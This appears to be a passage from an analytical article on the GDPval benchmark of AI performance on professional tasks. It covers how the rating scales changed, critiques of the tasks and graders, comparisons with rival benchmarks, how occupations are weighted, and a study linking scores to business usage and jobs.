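On the old scale, Artificial Analysis had rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. Both ratings fell by roughly 240 to 250 points when the scale changed, though neither model had become worse. Claude's lead narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107, which lowered the share of comparisons it would be expected to win against GPT-5.5 from 67% to 65%.

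With human work at 1,000, the Elo formula can turn a rating into a predicted score against professionals. The ratings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 page allow a check against the official results from April:

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating, July 2026 | Predicted share against humans | Official wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,493.7 | 94% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 962.3 | 45% | 67.3% |

Results from the two tests differ widely, in opposite directions for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Elo counts a tie as half a win, while the official rate counts it as a full win, so counting GPT-5.5's ties the same way in both would widen its gap. For Gemini, ties could close the gap only if they made up about 45% of its comparisons, more than twice GPT-5.2's share. The scaffold, the judges and possibly the tasks also differed, and it is unclear from the published figures how much each matters. A rating well above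 1,000 is evidence that AI judges prefer a model's work to the human version, but it is not a substitute for human experts' judgment.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticized v2 on similar grounds soon after its release. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), he objected to its reliance on AI judges and to the unclear human rating.

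Between the June announcement and OpenAI's July launch, Claude Fable 5's rating also fell by about 58 points, Claude Opus 4.8's by about 38 and GPT-5.5's by about 37. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons and set a new reference point for the scale, to make ratings more stable as it added new models.

### Version 2.1 and the current ranking

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, now sets its scale by fixing the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points rather than by human performance. Readers can still see which models lead, but they can't use the old 1,000-point line to compare models with professionals.

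In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Even a real ten-point lead would mean winning only about 51% of comparisons. Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice among the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,830 points at its maximum effort setting and 1,753 at the next setting down. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

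In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight, 20%, in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the firm's main ranking, which combines several tests into one score. Version 5.0 of the index, current in October 2026, excludes GDPval-AA, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the additional evaluations.

One likely reason is that its tasks are public, so developers can train models on them. Artificial Analysis had doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in September to make gaming harder. Public access to the tasks can't be the whole explanation, since version 5.0 still includes some public tests.

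AA-Briefcase is the largest test of office work in the new index, with a weight of 15%. Its 91 private tasks belong to business projects that last several weeks, and models have to find what they need among Slack messages, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and other files. This makes the tasks messy, more like real office work than GDPval's neatly packaged requests. But models still get no feedback, cannot ask questions, and do not carry their work over from one task to the next.

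## What outside reviews and usage data say about the scores

Before a model receives a GDPval task, someone has already decided what to produce, gathered the files and written complete instructions. In most offices, that preparation is part of the job. Brand and Burnham made this their main criticism in February 2026. In these one-shot tasks, a model doesn't have to search a shared drive or account for company policies or parallel projects. Removing confidential and personal data may have simplified the files further.

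The reviewers also ask whether OpenAI gave task writers enough incentive to include the complications of real work, since they did not know how the company paid the writers. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts earned occasional bonuses for higher output in addition to hourly pay, subject to quality checks. These bonuses could discourage writers from adding detail, even though hourly pay gives them time for it.

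### Web research, hindsight and the graders

More than half of the tasks rely on research on the live web, which changes. Brand and Burnham found broken links in only two of the published tasks, but they expect more over time. They estimate that about 5% of the tasks concern a period that was in the future when the task was written but has since ended. One such task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model attempting it in 2026 can look up what happened, but the human expert could not.

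Hindsight can explain only a little of the rise in scores. It could help on 11 tasks, or five percent of those published. Even if models had gone from losing every comparison on those tasks to winning every one, the total score would have risen by only five points, while OpenAI's reported score rose by 46 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Brand and Burnham could not tell whether OpenAI does anything to make GDPval's graders judge work as a paying customer would, instead of by appearance. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, tells its evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would. OpenAI has said nothing about its later grading panels, and that omission matters more because layout may have swayed the graders in 2025.

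### The shortened prompts

OpenAI ran an experiment relevant to the complaint about complete instructions. Its researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by cutting directions for finding data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting requirements for the deliverable. Human experts then graded GPT-5's work on the shortened prompts. The model did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

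The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates are not directly comparable with the headline scores. It shows that the full prompts helped GPT-5, but not how far GPT-5 trails a person when a request is vague, because the paper describes no group of professionals who worked from the short prompts. A professional who did not know which format the boss wanted could also have asked, while GPT-5 had to guess. Newer models may handle vague requests better.

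Patwardhan and colleagues had acknowledged most of this before Epoch AI's review. They list the precise, one-shot prompts among the test's limitations, and note that working out what to do often takes effort in real life. Their disagreement with Brand and Burnham is small, since both groups expect models with higher scores to be more useful. Brand and Burnham add that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could do a whole job. They expect professionals' work to change as programmers' work has with coding agents, with less time spent producing work and more spent planning, delegating and checking it.

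### Two tests with much lower scores

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other tests of digital work, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. The Remote Labor Index, run by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to create tasks for AI developers. The test places each task in a file system cluttered with duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' documents.

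| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, audio and similar projects |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Many more than needed | Only those needed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
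| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks facts against a rubric | Experts compare with human work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count how often experts find the model's work at least as good as a human's, so the 70-point gap between them probably comes from the tasks and tools. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and models' win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer. The projects also require 3D models, animations or musical arrangements, which are harder for language models to produce than documents. One of the index's test setups ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so models had to use weaker substitutes. Another supplied a separate video generator that garbled text, and those errors counted against the tested model.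 The organizers later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, so length can't explain its low score. Clutter and the lack of web access probably lowered it. The tools may have too, since models had to manage 79 of them, many of which only wrapped ordinary Python libraries that models could already use. Mercor also revised the tasks with help from AI models to make them harder, so the low starting score was partly deliberate. The grader checks facts instead of comparing the result with a person's work, so the 30% score doesn't show how often a banker or lawyer would have passed.

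By late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led APEX-Agents with 75.5% (±4.7 points), according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. This was about the same as GDPval's top score in February. Mercor released version 1.1 of the dataset in the meantime, so changes to the tasks may account for some of the increase. Still, such a large rise suggests that cluttered files were not a lasting obstacle. The 4% score on the Remote Labor Index dates from February and is too old to describe current models.

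### Whose work the average represents

Even with realistic tasks, the average score could be misleading if the tasks came from the wrong mix of jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues do not describe weighting the headline score by wages or employment, so each of the 44 occupations makes up 2.3% of it. If OpenAI weighted occupations by total wages, general and operations managers would make up 16% of the score and concierges 0.06%.

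The sectors would shift too:

| Sector | Share of the score | Share of the listed wages |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Retail trade | 9.1% | 19.5% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Wholesale trade | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Manufacturing | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Government | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 11.4% | 2.1% |
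| Information | 11.4% | 1.2% |

Real estate and information together make up almost 23% of the score but little more than 3% of the wages. It is hard to guess whether weighting by wages would raise or lower the result, because it would double the influence of retail and cut that of government by about two thirds, and in 2025 the best models came close to parity in both.

One practical argument against weighting the average by wages is that the five published tasks for general managers would decide 16% of the score, so a few odd tasks or harsh graders could move it by several points. The full set, with 30 tasks per occupation, would suit weighting better. But a plain average measures how wide a range of professional work a model can do, so multiplying it by the $3 trillion in wages would not show how much work AI could take over.

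In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared GDPval's coverage with that of other tests. They had a language model match tasks from 43 tests of AI agents to the job families and work activities in O*NET, then checked a sample of 90 by hand and found around 90% agreement.

GDPval's 220 published tasks covered 11 of 23 job families (47.8%), which tied with GAIA, a test of general research questions, for the highest figure. GDPval also covered the most skills, 24 of 41 (58.5%). OpenAI's own mapping had found a similar number, 26. A single task can be enough to count a category as covered, so these percentages can overstate how thoroughly GDPval tests that category. However, the job families include physical work that no computer-based test could cover well, and all 43 tests together reached only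 56.5% of them.

GDPval compares more favorably on management. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, yet only 1.4% of the test examples they mapped involve it, and programming dominates. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, puts managers' total pay at $1.33 trillion a year, more than twice the $564 billion that computing and mathematical workers earn. In GDPval, seven of the 44 occupations are management jobs, and they account for 16% of the tasks. Like the other tests, which largely leave out interaction with other people, GDPval has no live communication.

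*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks made by the company Snorkel AI. GDPWorks adds 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and bioinformatics scientists, and brings the combined total to 80. Its tasks typically come with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. Like GDPval's tasks, they are not weighted by GDP.

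The paper also casts doubt on OpenAI's time estimates. It puts the median time for an expert to complete one of the 220 GDPval tasks at 2.34 hours, less than half of OpenAI's five hours. Both figures are people's estimates. If the tasks are shorter, AI would save less time once someone has reviewed its work.

### The case against covering the whole economy

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a rival test in November 2026 and argues that a test should not try to represent the economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it "a mistake" to build a general test from shares of GDP or the O*NET list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models earn back their cost, so they think a test of frontier progress should concentrate on those fields.

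Kan and colleagues consider GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models because OpenAI designed it before AI agents were in wide use. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard lists 206 tasks and covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research itself. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when GDPx launched.

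They have a good case if the purpose is to tell leading models apart. But their own test is too hard to do this in places, since almost every model scored exactly zero on its finance and legal tasks. Employers can also learn little from the overall 12% about how well these models handle ordinary work, because they looked for tasks that leading models would usually fail, and safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some fields.

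GDPx's choice of fields makes it the weaker tool for warning about changes in the labor market. AI companies may earn most of their early revenue from chip designers and traders while insurance offices and government agencies hire fewer clerks, and a test that leaves out those offices would miss the drop in hiring.

### Do higher scores predict more use?

In a study published on December 2, 2026, OpenAI researchers Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar compared GDPval with how businesses that subscribe to ChatGPT use its models. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to frontier reasoning models, the large models meant for harder problems, grew 3.5-fold per active user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests rose about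 2.5-fold.

Businesses could have switched for many reasons, so the researchers checked whether that growth was related to GDPval performance. For each of 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and administration, they compared the improvement in GDPval performance that came with GPT-5.6 to the proportional growth in the frontier models' share of use. Departments with larger GDPval gains tended to have faster growth, with a correlation of 0.34. OpenAI gave no official GDPval score when it launched GPT-5.6 in July, but given this comparison, it evidently had results that it left off the launch page.

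The correlation is 0.34, on a scale where 1 means the two measures rise together along a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that a linear relationship with the other measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in usage growth between departments. The remaining 88% came from other factors, including chance.

Nineteen departments is also a small number. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation *r* into a value *z* with a nearly normal distribution:

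*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

With *r* = 0.34, *z* is about 0.354. Its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), which for 19 departments is 1/√16, or 0.25. The 95% interval for *z* is therefore 0.354 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.136 to 0.844. Converting these limits back into correlations gives a range of about −0.14 to 0.69. The calculation is rough, because it treats the departments as independent draws from a larger population, but the data are consistent with a fairly strong link, a weak one or none. With 19 departments, a correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual significance test.

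The true correlation could be stronger than 0.34 if the GDPval gains for each department rest on few tasks, because random errors in those gains would pull the measured correlation toward zero. But a department such as engineering might benefit more from a new model and also try new tools sooner, without either causing the other. The comparison covers only one model upgrade. It also covers only one company's customers, so a business that moved from ChatGPT to Claude would count as lost use even if its staff relied on AI more than before.

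Newsroom America quotes the researchers as concluding that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but do not capture other influences on usage. That is a fair reading as long as it is treated as tentative.

The study offers only weak support for SemiAnalysis' bet on a few specialized fields. Technical departments did use frontier models more, but the share of messages that the average user in a research department sent to them was only 1.18 times the average business user's share. Revenue could still be more concentrated than messages, because some users send far more messages or pay more for each one.

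### From use to jobs

Even a reliable forecast of AI use would not predict employment, and AI's capability can clearly far exceed its use. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares the share of tasks on which AI could save people time with the share on which they use Anthropic's Claude to a significant extent. The first share was larger in every major occupational group, though including ChatGPT and other products would close some of the gap.

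The time people save by using a model depends on how much of their job it helps with. Suppose suitable tasks take up 20% of an accountant's week, and the model lets the accountant finish them 1.5 times as fast, including review, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-5.2. Those tasks then take 13.3% of the week, which saves 6.7%. The firm could do the same work with about 7% fewer accountant hours, or keep everyone and take on about 7% more clients, especially if lower costs let it cut its prices. A GDPval score helps estimate how much faster the tasks get done, but not what share of the week they take up or how many new clients the firm would gain.

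In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, and that AI would free people for creative work and judgment. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a commentary on the launch, agrees that tests like GDPval miss meetings, office talk and the slow work of earning a client's trust. But it points out that beginners also learn by doing routine tasks. Junior lawyers spend years drafting memos before they argue important cases. If a firm gives the memos to a model, it may keep its senior lawyers and stop hiring juniors. Total employment would then change slowly at first, so an early effect would be easier to see in entry-level job openings. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no hiring data to test it.

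*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report from OpenAI's separate project with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Demand for freelancers is a closer measure of employment than the number of ChatGPT requests, but budgets for AI-related projects can grow while other freelancers lose work.

None of these studies links GDPval scores to hiring, wages or output. A direct test would check whether score gains in each occupation predict its job openings, pay or output six months or a year later. With only the five published tasks per occupation, estimates of those gains would be very uncertain, so the test would probably need the full set, most of which only OpenAI can use.
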